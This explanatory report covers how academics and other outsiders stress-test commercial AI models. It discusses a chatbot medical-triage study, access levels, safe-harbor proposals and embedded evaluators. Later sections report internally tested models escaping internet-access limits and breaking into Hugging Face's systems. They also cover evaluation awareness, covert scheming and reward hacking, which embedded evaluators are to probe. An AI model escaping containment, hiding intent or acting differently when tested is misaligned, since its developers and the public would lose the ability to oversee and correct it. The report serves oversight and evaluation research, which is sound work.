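# Independent stress-testing of commercial AI models by academics: access, benefits and limits

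## What academic stress-testing is and how a test runs

In academic stress-testing of commercial AI, university researchers deliberately search for conditions that cause failures in models that companies sell or offer to the public, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A benchmark, by contrast, measures average performance on a fixed set of tasks, and a model with a high average can still fail badly in the rare case that matters. When the tester plays an adversary or a careless user, the work is called red teaming, a term AI researchers took from computer security. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of flaws that outside researchers had found in released systems by early 2024, including leaks of private data and weaknesses that appear in less widely spoken languages.

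### Who tests, and on whose terms

Academics are one of five kinds of tester, which differ in who picks the question, who pays and who decides whether to make the results public.

| Tester | Picks the question | Pays | Decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | The company | The company | The company |
| Contracted evaluators | The company, or both together | Usually the company | The evaluator, once the company approves |
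| Government institutes | The institute, within the access it gets | Taxpayers | The institute, within any terms it accepted for access |
| Academics | The researcher | Grants and universities, sometimes with free usage from the company | The researcher and a journal |
| Individual flaw hunters | The company in a bounty program, otherwise the hunter | The company in a bounty program, otherwise nobody | The company in a bounty program, otherwise the hunter |

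Contracted evaluators include specialist organizations such as METR and Apollo Research. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. Government institutes are publicly funded. In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and Kenya. Government institutes still need a company's consent to test anything the public cannot access because safety testing is voluntary for companies, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes.

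Individuals who look for flaws in AI models range from professional security researchers to curious users. Some take part in formal programs such as OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025), for which the company chose the subject, admitted people by application or invitation, and put every prompt, output and finding under a non-disclosure agreement. Others work informally and post what they find on social media.

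A "third-party" tester is only required to be outside the company. To be independent, a tester must also have questions, funding and publication that the company does not control. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) distinguishes first-party audits, which a company conducts on its own products, from second-party audits by a contractual partner such as a customer, and third-party audits by an ostensibly independent body. It reserves the word "external" for testers with no employment or contract ties to the company, so a consultant on the company's payroll can be third-party without being external.

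Professors work on both sides of that line. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) reports that OpenAI paid Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the university, to try to make GPT-4 "do something bad", and that he had privileged access to the model. White was one of about 50 academics and other experts whom OpenAI hired before the model's launch. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reports that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work over several months, that most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour, and that OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model. OpenAI later set up a standing network of such experts. Under its terms, the company selects the members, chooses who joins each project, pays them, and has them work under a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2023).

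Under those terms the company holds all three controls, though the professor may be as expert and candid as ever and the work may do a lot of good. The same professor could test the same model a year later on a university grant and be fully independent, so it makes more sense to ask about the arrangement than about the person. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 show how a company can control publication. Outside assessors may use their results in academic work only if OpenAI first approves the text in writing, and anything an unreleased model produces is confidential. OpenAI says it reviews the text to protect confidential information and check facts, which is reasonable, but a right of approval also covers findings the company would rather not see published. One excerpt exempts academic results from confidentiality if they were obtained on a version already open to the public.

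*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Evaluators must be free from undue influence by the developer and by whoever supplies the computing and access, and they must have the means to run and repeat tests and the funding to continue. The paper's evidence includes a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenyan staff wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. An academic with a grant for only one round of tests would also fall short of this standard.

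Some studies mix academic and company ties. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) worked largely from universities on *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They had a grant from the UK's government institute, which had no say in the design. Two of them also work for Microsoft and own its stock, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings. Microsoft sells its own assistant and has backed OpenAI, several of whose models were tested. The researchers declare their Microsoft jobs and stock, leaving readers to judge how much these matter.

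### One test, step by step

A study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York is a good example because its question, whether a chatbot recognizes a medical emergency, is harmless. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer health feature that OpenAI launched on January 7, 2026. They sent their first prompts two days after the launch.

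Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers began by defining four levels: stay at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see one within 24 to 48 hours (C), and go to the emergency department now (D). They called an answer "under-triage" if it was less urgent than the right one. This is the more worrying error because it can delay lifesaving treatment, while the opposite error mostly wastes time and money.

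Next came the cases. The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory values. That made 60. Three physicians then separately assigned the right level to each case, working from published guidelines. Their agreement matters a great deal, because a test can be no sharper than its answer key. The usual measure is kappa:

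κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The three physicians reached 0.90. The answer key is less certain in psychiatry, where the 50 clinicians who rated Weilnhammer and colleagues' 112 cases reached 0.50.

The Mount Sinai team then ran each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether the case included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. The 60 cases produced 960 answers. In borderline cases, the misleading remark raised the share of changed recommendations from 8 in 240 to 32 in 240. Race and sex made no significant difference, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

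Newcomers tend to forget to repeat each prompt. A chatbot draws each word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each of their 960 prompts once, which is a weakness. Repetition does not always matter much, and Weilnhammer and colleagues got nearly the same ratings each time when they sent each message three times. But it can matter a lot. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same asthma emergency 25 times and got the right letter 4 times, so a tester who asked once might have recorded either a right or a wrong answer.

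Researchers then have to grade the answers. The Mount Sinai team required the chatbot to pick a letter, which makes grading easy but is not how patients ask for help. When answers are in ordinary prose, there may be thousands to judge, so researchers often use another language model and check its grades against people's. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, two coauthors coded 240 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The AI grader agreed with them about as often (81.6 percent) as they agreed with each other (82.6 percent).

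Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two AI graders, which disagreed on 11.5 percent of one set of prose answers. They also asked a physician to audit a sample of mostly difficult answers. On the 15 most contested answers, the physician always interpreted the chatbot's advice the same way as at least one of the graders. But the physician often disagreed with the answer key, which included the care they considered right for only 6 of the 15.

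ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 emergency answers, an error rate of 51.6 percent. Those answers came from four cases, each in 16 versions, and covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The team found no under-triage in 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. The result is a serious warning about emergencies that depend on how an illness is progressing, but it does not show that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies.

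The format of the test also affects the under-triage rate. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the same four cases, in their basic version, through six other models. The models under-triaged 17 percent of the time with the original prompts, 50 percent when the cases were rewritten in a patient's own words and answered in prose, and 21 percent when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter. Graders coded every under-triaged prose answer as level C. These answers typically advised the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. The team did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so its results do not overturn the original count for that product, but they make it hard to treat that count as a general property of chatbots.

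Other tests have produced lower rates. Weilnhammer and colleagues found 23 misses in 415 answers to psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.8 to 15.9 percent. The interval is wide because the 15 chatbots all faced versions of the same 28 emergencies. Treating the answers as unrelated would narrow it to roughly 3 to 8 percent and overstate the precision. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, reports under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1.

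The last two steps are disclosure and publication. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw customarily tells the company first and gives it time to fix the flaw, a practice AI researchers borrowed from computer security. This matters most when publication would help an attacker, which is not the case for a misjudged asthma attack. The reporting process is awkward. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Many researchers did not know that the companies' own channels existed, and a tester whose finding affected several companies had to report it to each one separately.

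Ramaswamy and colleagues published their study on February 23, 2026, and released their prompts and the chatbot's answers in full. Because of that release, others were able to rerun the cases and dispute what the headline figure meant.

### Access and timing

All of these tests used black-box access, meaning the testers could only send inputs and read outputs. The Mount Sinai team used the website, as a patient would, and could not adjust the settings that control randomness. Weilnhammer and colleagues used an API, an interface that lets outside programs send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. The API let them fix those settings, but it bypassed the instructions and filters that companies add to their consumer products.

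Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, or permission to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). White-box access lets the tester inspect and alter the model's internal states, directly or through a controlled interface. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model because its trained parameters are free to download. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators of the leading commercial systems get black-box access through an API.

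Timing depends on the company even more than access does. Before release, nobody can test a model unless its developer agrees. OpenAI has given selected assessors early versions, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says its members choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also promised places in September 2026 for embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company. Academics who want to test before release therefore have to be selected and accept the company's terms. Nearly all of them instead wait for the launch, when they need an account and a budget.

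The advantage of waiting is that the tester sees the system people actually use. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who tested GPT-4 before its launch, told Murgia that "things behave differently once they're actually in use". The disadvantage is that the public encounters the failures first. ChatGPT Health had been open for 47 days when the Mount Sinai results appeared. Companies also withdraw models. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried in August 2026 to repeat some trials that had failed in March, they could not rerun six because the service they used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4.

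### The positions and the disputed questions

There are four positions on who should do this testing and on what terms. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues want to protect every good-faith tester with a safe harbor, a company's promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow stated rules. The approach in *Frontier AI Auditing* relies on a few vetted evaluators with deep access. Companies want to decide when outsiders test and how deeply. Skeptics doubt that outside tests give much assurance on any terms, a view summed up by the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Even the UK AI Security Institute, which runs such tests and values them, considers the science too young to certify a system as safe. The disagreement is about five questions: whether outsiders find failures that companies miss, how much access a valid test needs, what testing costs, whether company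 rules and the law keep academics out, and whether models become safer as a result.

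## The case for protecting every good-faith tester

In March 2024 Longpre and 22 colleagues, most of them at American universities, published their safe harbor proposal with an open letter to AI companies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests: a legal safe harbor for good-faith research that follows established disclosure rules, and fairer access, with independent reviewers rather than companies screening researchers' applications.

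A good-faith tester looks for flaws in order to get them fixed, takes care not to harm anyone, and uses the results mainly to make the system safer. This definition comes from computer security, but here it is widened to cover testing for any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids. Someone studying whether a chatbot writes hate speech would therefore qualify, as would someone looking for a way into the company's servers.

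### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the number of people exposed. ChatGPT had over 100 million weekly users when *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (Longpre, 2024) was written, and by that October Longpre put the worldwide audience for general-purpose AI at more than a billion. At that scale, even rare failures happen often. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong and 100 million people each have one conversation a week, 100 people are affected every week. Companies also keep retraining models and adjusting safeguards after release, so a clean test result from before launch may not hold a few months later.

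The authors then argue that company safety teams are too small, and their members too alike, to foresee what will go wrong for all these users. A team that tests thoroughly in English can still miss failures in a language none of its members speaks. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to the US Congress, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) contrast these teams with the thousands of university researchers who they say are eager to test the same systems. The premise can be true even if company staff are careful and honest, because it requires only that the failures be more varied than the people looking for them. The dozens of flaws that outsiders had found by early 2024 give it some support.

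Several companies have hired more outside testers, but the authors object that a company that picks its own testers can favor people who share its outlook, and that testers who hope to be invited back have a reason to go easy. They quote a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and a dozen other groups: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework." They also report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programs, while applicants without connections might never hear back. This is an impression rather than a count of who got in. Even if it is wrong, a company's power to choose its testers creates a conflict of interest.

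Researchers whom companies haven't chosen have to work under the ordinary terms of service, which prohibited much of this testing and let companies close accounts or sue. According to the authors, fear of these penalties affects research long before anyone loses an account. Researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, pick safer subjects, such as text instead of images, or show their findings only to a few friends. Losing an account can also halt a researcher's other projects. Longpre adds that some worry criticizing companies will hurt their chances of getting jobs there.

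This premise has the weakest evidence. It rests on informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do safety research. The authors acknowledge that this leaves out anyone whom fear had kept out of the field. It also leaves out researchers who never thought about the terms of service, so the sample could understate or overstate the fear. Academics also publish a great deal of red teaming, which is hard to reconcile with widespread fear. Klyman and colleagues reply that much of it comes from labs with direct connections to the companies whose models they test, but they give no figures.

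The authors conclude from these premises that companies should commit in advance to protecting good-faith testers. They argue that lenient enforcement is not enough because researchers cannot plan around it. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, yet many researchers were still tentative about testing its models. With a public promise, researchers would know before they began how the company would treat them. ARVA, a nonprofit to which one of the authors belongs, adds that companies that invite reports can build the capacity to turn them into fixes.

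Fear may deter researchers, but that does not show that a promise of protection would bring many of them back, or that their tests would be good. Nobody had measured this in 2024, and the paper calls for more empirical work on the trade-offs. Its best answer is that the promise places little burden on companies, so even a modest gain in testing could justify it.

### The legal safe harbor

The authors are mainly concerned with two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, allows a company to sue someone who accesses its computers without authorization or goes beyond the access granted. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how the anti-hacking law applies to someone who tricks a chatbot into misbehaving. But OpenAI had already alleged that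 the *New York Times* hacked ChatGPT to get evidence for its copyright suit, when the company asked a court to dismiss claims in that case.

Because the anti-hacking law depends on authorization, a company can remove much of the legal risk to researchers by declaring in advance that it authorizes their work. In the proposed model text, the company also gives up copyright claims over bypassed safeguards, waives conflicting terms of service for the research only, and agrees to make the researcher's good faith known if someone else sues.

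In return, researchers must test only the systems the company lists, and must not disrupt them or harm users. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if releasing them would be illegal. Anyone who comes across other people's private data must stop, report it and delete any copies.

Under this arrangement, a professor, a student and a hobbyist all get the same protection regardless of credentials, but only if they follow the rules. The most important condition, according to the authors, is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved in their policies at the time. Otherwise the company could decide, after embarrassing press coverage, that the researcher had acted in bad faith.

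The promise binds only the company that makes it, so it does not protect testers from criminal charges. Generating some kinds of images is a crime in certain places, whatever the purpose. The authors therefore ask governments to issue their own guidelines and, where appropriate, protections for this kind of testing.

### The technical safe harbor

The technical safe harbor would keep researchers from losing their accounts, which can happen even if they are safe from lawsuits. It is harder to design than the legal one because the company has to act while the account is in use, when a study of whether a model helps fraudsters can look very much like fraud. The authors offer two ways to tell them apart.

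One is to let universities and nonprofits decide who gets access:

1. The company gives a trusted organization its own API keys, the credentials that identify whose requests are reaching the model.
2. The organization reviews its researchers' proposals and authorizes the ones it trusts.
3. The company can trace any misuse to the organization's keys, and the organization is responsible for it.

Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The authors suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program through which companies donate usage credits to researchers. They warn that the scheme could fail if companies choose a few friendly partners and shut out their critics, so they want the program to help select the partners, including foreign universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI.

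The other way is an appeals process. Before starting, researchers would register their names, API keys and affiliations, the sensitive topics they plan to test, and a timetable. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. If the researcher had registered, staff would check whether they belonged to a recognized institution, whether the flagged activity matched the plan, and whether there was any sign that they had broken the disclosure rules. If staff still had doubts, they could suspend the account but would have to give the researcher's institution a reason. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in perhaps 30 days.

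Both schemes depend on affiliation, which makes the technical safe harbor narrower than the legal one. The proposal's example of an unfair suspension is an artist whose account was repeatedly closed by Midjourney, an image-generation company. An artist without a university or nonprofit to vouch for the work might not pass the check. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) describes the technical safe harbor as protection for "vetted researchers". So the proposal would shield every good-faith tester from lawsuits, but it would reliably protect the accounts only of testers who have an institution willing to sponsor them.

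### Two precedents

The proposal follows the example of computer security, where researchers also used to face legal threats for reporting flaws. As late as 2021, the state of Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had pointed out a security hole in a state website. Companies gradually came to see such reports as useful. Many now publish rules for reporting flaws and promise not to sue people who follow them, and some pay for reports through bug bounties. Google pays more than $12 million a year, according to Longpre.

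In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It also said that breaking a website's terms of service, for instance by embellishing a dating profile, would not be enough for a federal charge. The department added that calling something research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith, such as those who look for flaws in devices in order to extort the owners. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before they bring any case under the law.

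The policy has limits as a precedent. It doesn't stop private lawsuits or prosecutions under state anti-hacking laws, some of which are broader than the federal law, as EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) points out. It may not have changed much in practice, since the department said it had never been interested in prosecuting this kind of work. It also covers only the search for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which is a different kind of flaw from a chatbot's tendency to give racist answers.

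Companies' own promises are not universal either. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other organizations, introduced a standard safe harbor for security research in 2022 and turns it on by default for new programs. *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the security-tool maker pwnkit, found it in 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account, or 29 percent. The share offering some protection is probably higher, because companies can write their own promises instead, as Anthropic has done.

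The authors cite social media as a warning of what happens without protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, described the pattern in a 2022 white paper. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University studied disinformation in Facebook advertising with a browser plug-in that volunteers installed to share the ads they saw. They found that Facebook's supposedly complete archive of political ads was missing tens of thousands. In the fall of 2020, Facebook demanded that they shut the plug-in down because its terms prohibited automated data collection. They refused, and Facebook suspended their accounts, cutting off their access to the company's official research tools.

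Those tools were unreliable anyway. Facebook took almost two years to release the first data from a much-praised academic partnership, and later admitted that the data contained major errors. Facebook also broke up the team that had built another tool, CrowdTangle, after journalists used it for unflattering stories.

AI companies have even more control over outside research than social media companies had. Researchers can study many social media posts without anyone's permission, but conversations with a chatbot are private, and testing a commercial model usually requires an account that the company can close.

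The Knight Institute's experience also counts against relying on voluntary promises. In 2018 it asked Facebook to write a safe harbor for researchers into its terms of service. Facebook considered the idea for months and then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of research tools from bad-faith ones. The institute then proposed legislation instead.

### When a bad actor claims to be a researcher

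Facebook's objection is harder to dismiss for AI. A security researcher can often prove that a flaw exists without taking any data, and Anthropic's rules for security testers require them to do no more than that. But a chatbot tester proves the flaw by getting the forbidden answer, and so ends up with the same text a criminal would want.

The authors conclude that a safe harbor would not make misuse any easier than it already is. Protection would depend on what a person did, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards, and not on whether they call themselves a researcher. Suppose a company catches a man using its model to write hundreds of phishing emails, and he says he is measuring how useful it is to fraudsters. If he sent the emails to real people, he harmed them and probably broke the law, so he has no protection. He also has no protection if he found a weakness and kept it to himself,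 because that breaks the disclosure rules. Under the appeals scheme, the company could suspend him at once if he had not registered.

This works well against someone who has already done harm, but less well if the man has sent nothing and says his study is unfinished. An honest researcher three days into a month of testing would look the same, with a folder of phishing emails and no report. Registration would help tell them apart, but only if the honest researcher had registered, which the legal safe harbor does not require.

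Someone who wants the dangerous output could also follow every rule, report the flaw on time and keep what he learned. Judging him afterwards cannot take that knowledge back. The harm is small for phishing emails, since fraudsters have other ways to write them. It could be very large for help with a biological weapon, and it is hard to see how any rule applied afterwards could deal with it. Klyman and colleagues argue that more testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. That is plausible for an intelligence service but much less so for a lone amateur. The original paper is more cautious. It acknowledges a tension between admitting more researchers and ensuring that they all follow the disclosure rules, and says that the counterarguments need more attention.

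Judging good faith after the fact also burdens honest testers. If the company disputes their good faith, they may have to prove it in court, and the Knight Institute observes that few researchers can risk litigation against a large platform. An independent reviewer would be cheaper, but the proposal includes one only for suspended accounts. It also leaves open what it would mean for a university to be "responsible" for misuse of its keys. A university that risked losing access for all its researchers would probably become a strict gatekeeper itself.

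### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that its customers can adopt. It resembles the academics' legal safe harbor, and HackerOne cites their memo to Congress among the recommendations it followed. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass technical protections. The company also exempts them from terms of service that would interfere with their research, and will confirm their good faith on request if someone else takes legal action against them. The statement also covers tests for unintended outputs and ways around safeguards, which ordinary security promises often leave out.

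HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. It says a company and a researcher who disagree should look to best practices and standards, but it does not name anyone to settle the matter if that fails.

The framework leaves out a good deal:

- **Accounts.** It contains no promise against suspension. The exemption from the terms of service weakens the grounds for a ban, but there is no appeals process.
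- **Other companies' models.** An adopter can authorize tests only of systems it owns or controls. A bank whose chatbot runs on another company's model can't give permission to test that model.
- **Scope.** Adoption does not change which systems a program accepts reports about.
- **Some conduct.** Withholding findings until the company pays may forfeit protection, as may copying a system to build a competing product.

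Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's framework, and HackerOne named no adopters at the launch. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programs. Neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the public record of its bounty program for May 7, 2026, does not show that the company has adopted the AI safe harbor. According to that record, the program excludes jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and harmful content, though Anthropic invites people to report them by email. Anthropic promises not to sue security researchers who follow its rules, but it keeps "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, a condition that Longpre and colleagues had objected to two years earlier.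 No other leading developer is confirmed to have adopted the safe harbor either.

Some companies have voluntarily taken partial steps toward this protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper. In March 2026, it opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). But a bounty pays for the flaws a company wants to hear about, and researchers studying other questions still need permission.

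The academics had stopped relying on companies' goodwill well before HackerOne's launch. By June 2024, several companies had indicated to Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government made them. The memo therefore asked Congress to add AI systems to a proposed safe harbor for social media research. By February 2025, Klyman and colleagues were calling on policymakers to mandate safe harbors wherever companies did not adopt them voluntarily. They pointed to the European Union, which already had legal protections for independent research on social media platforms.

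## The case for a few vetted evaluators with deep access

A safe harbor would protect researchers who test a company's commercial products, but it would not give them access to the company's internal models or systems. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got past limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces incidents like this to weaknesses in developers' internal monitoring and containment. Researchers with ordinary accounts could not have tested those defenses, even with a safe harbor.

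Supporters of vetted evaluators conclude that nobody can judge the most serious risks without non-public information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could do great damage inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, a problem called evaluation awareness. An evaluator inside the company could also study records of the model's ordinary work.

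Companies have good reasons not to publish all of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The proposed solution is for trusted experts to examine it on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions, much as accountants do with a company's books. The number of evaluators stays small because each one needs rare expertise and a security check, and every additional person who knows a secret could leak it.

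### Frontier AI auditing

The fullest version of this proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by several dozen researchers led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that studies AI evaluation. It proposes that outside experts use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a leading developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit covers the whole company because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold. Auditors look for deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

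One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and is the recommended baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look more closely at risks across the organization. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

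Even an auditor with far more access than any academic would still depend partly on the company's honesty. An audit can also go out of date within days, so the paper calls for each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when they no longer hold.

Several of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from it. Their safeguards for auditors' independence therefore deserve close scrutiny, though these affiliations are no reason to reject the argument.

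### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluation provides this kind of access. Evaluators work in the developer's offices and can use internal systems, read documents and talk to staff, much as inspectors do at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Charnock and colleagues say the main advantage is flexibility. An evaluator who notices something odd can ask an engineer about it and investigate further, while a remote tester can only send another prompt. Working on site also lets the company show evaluators sensitive systems under its own physical security.

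In an early trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In a second trial that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

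The first trial is good evidence that an insider's view can reveal flaws a company has missed, though it involved one person and one part of one company's defenses. The second shows how much an office visit can leave out. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work. The company would have to explain any refusal and publish a plan saying which recommendations it intended to follow.

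The heads of the leading companies endorsed the idea in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

### The conditions evaluators asked for

On September 18, more than 100 researchers, evaluators and others signed an open letter setting out what such access should involve. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), comes from a group of evaluation organizations, but many of those who signed are professors, including Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. It has five conditions:

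1. Evaluators are independent, disclose conflicts of interest and control what they write. AI companies do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise and encourages them to report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
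4. The company cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure even if they reach them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including one-on-one conversations with staff. Sensitive data about customers and other third parties is an exception.

The Forum has also published a standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to write down such conditions. According to the letter, early adopters include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. An evaluator can use the standard to report on its working conditions even when they fall short of it, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI.

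### OpenAI's pilot, condition by condition

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four evaluators: Apollo Research and METR, which had both worked with OpenAI before; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the scope of several assessments, and Transluce published its own terms.

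| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | How models change during training, and how to find and fix problems | The models' internals, analyzed with Goodfire's own tools |
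| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behavior and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results, and reward hacking means earning them without really doing the task.

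Transluce has the clearest terms on independence. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but helping a company's researchers is different from giving the public an independent judgment.

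The pilot partly meets the condition on varied expertise. The four organizations use different methods and will study different questions, but all the initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None is aimed at the kind of failure the Mount Sinai team found in ChatGPT Health. The scopes are also narrow. METR, for example, can set its own priorities, but only within one training run.

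The publication terms are the most mixed. Transluce controls its own report and will say what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable.

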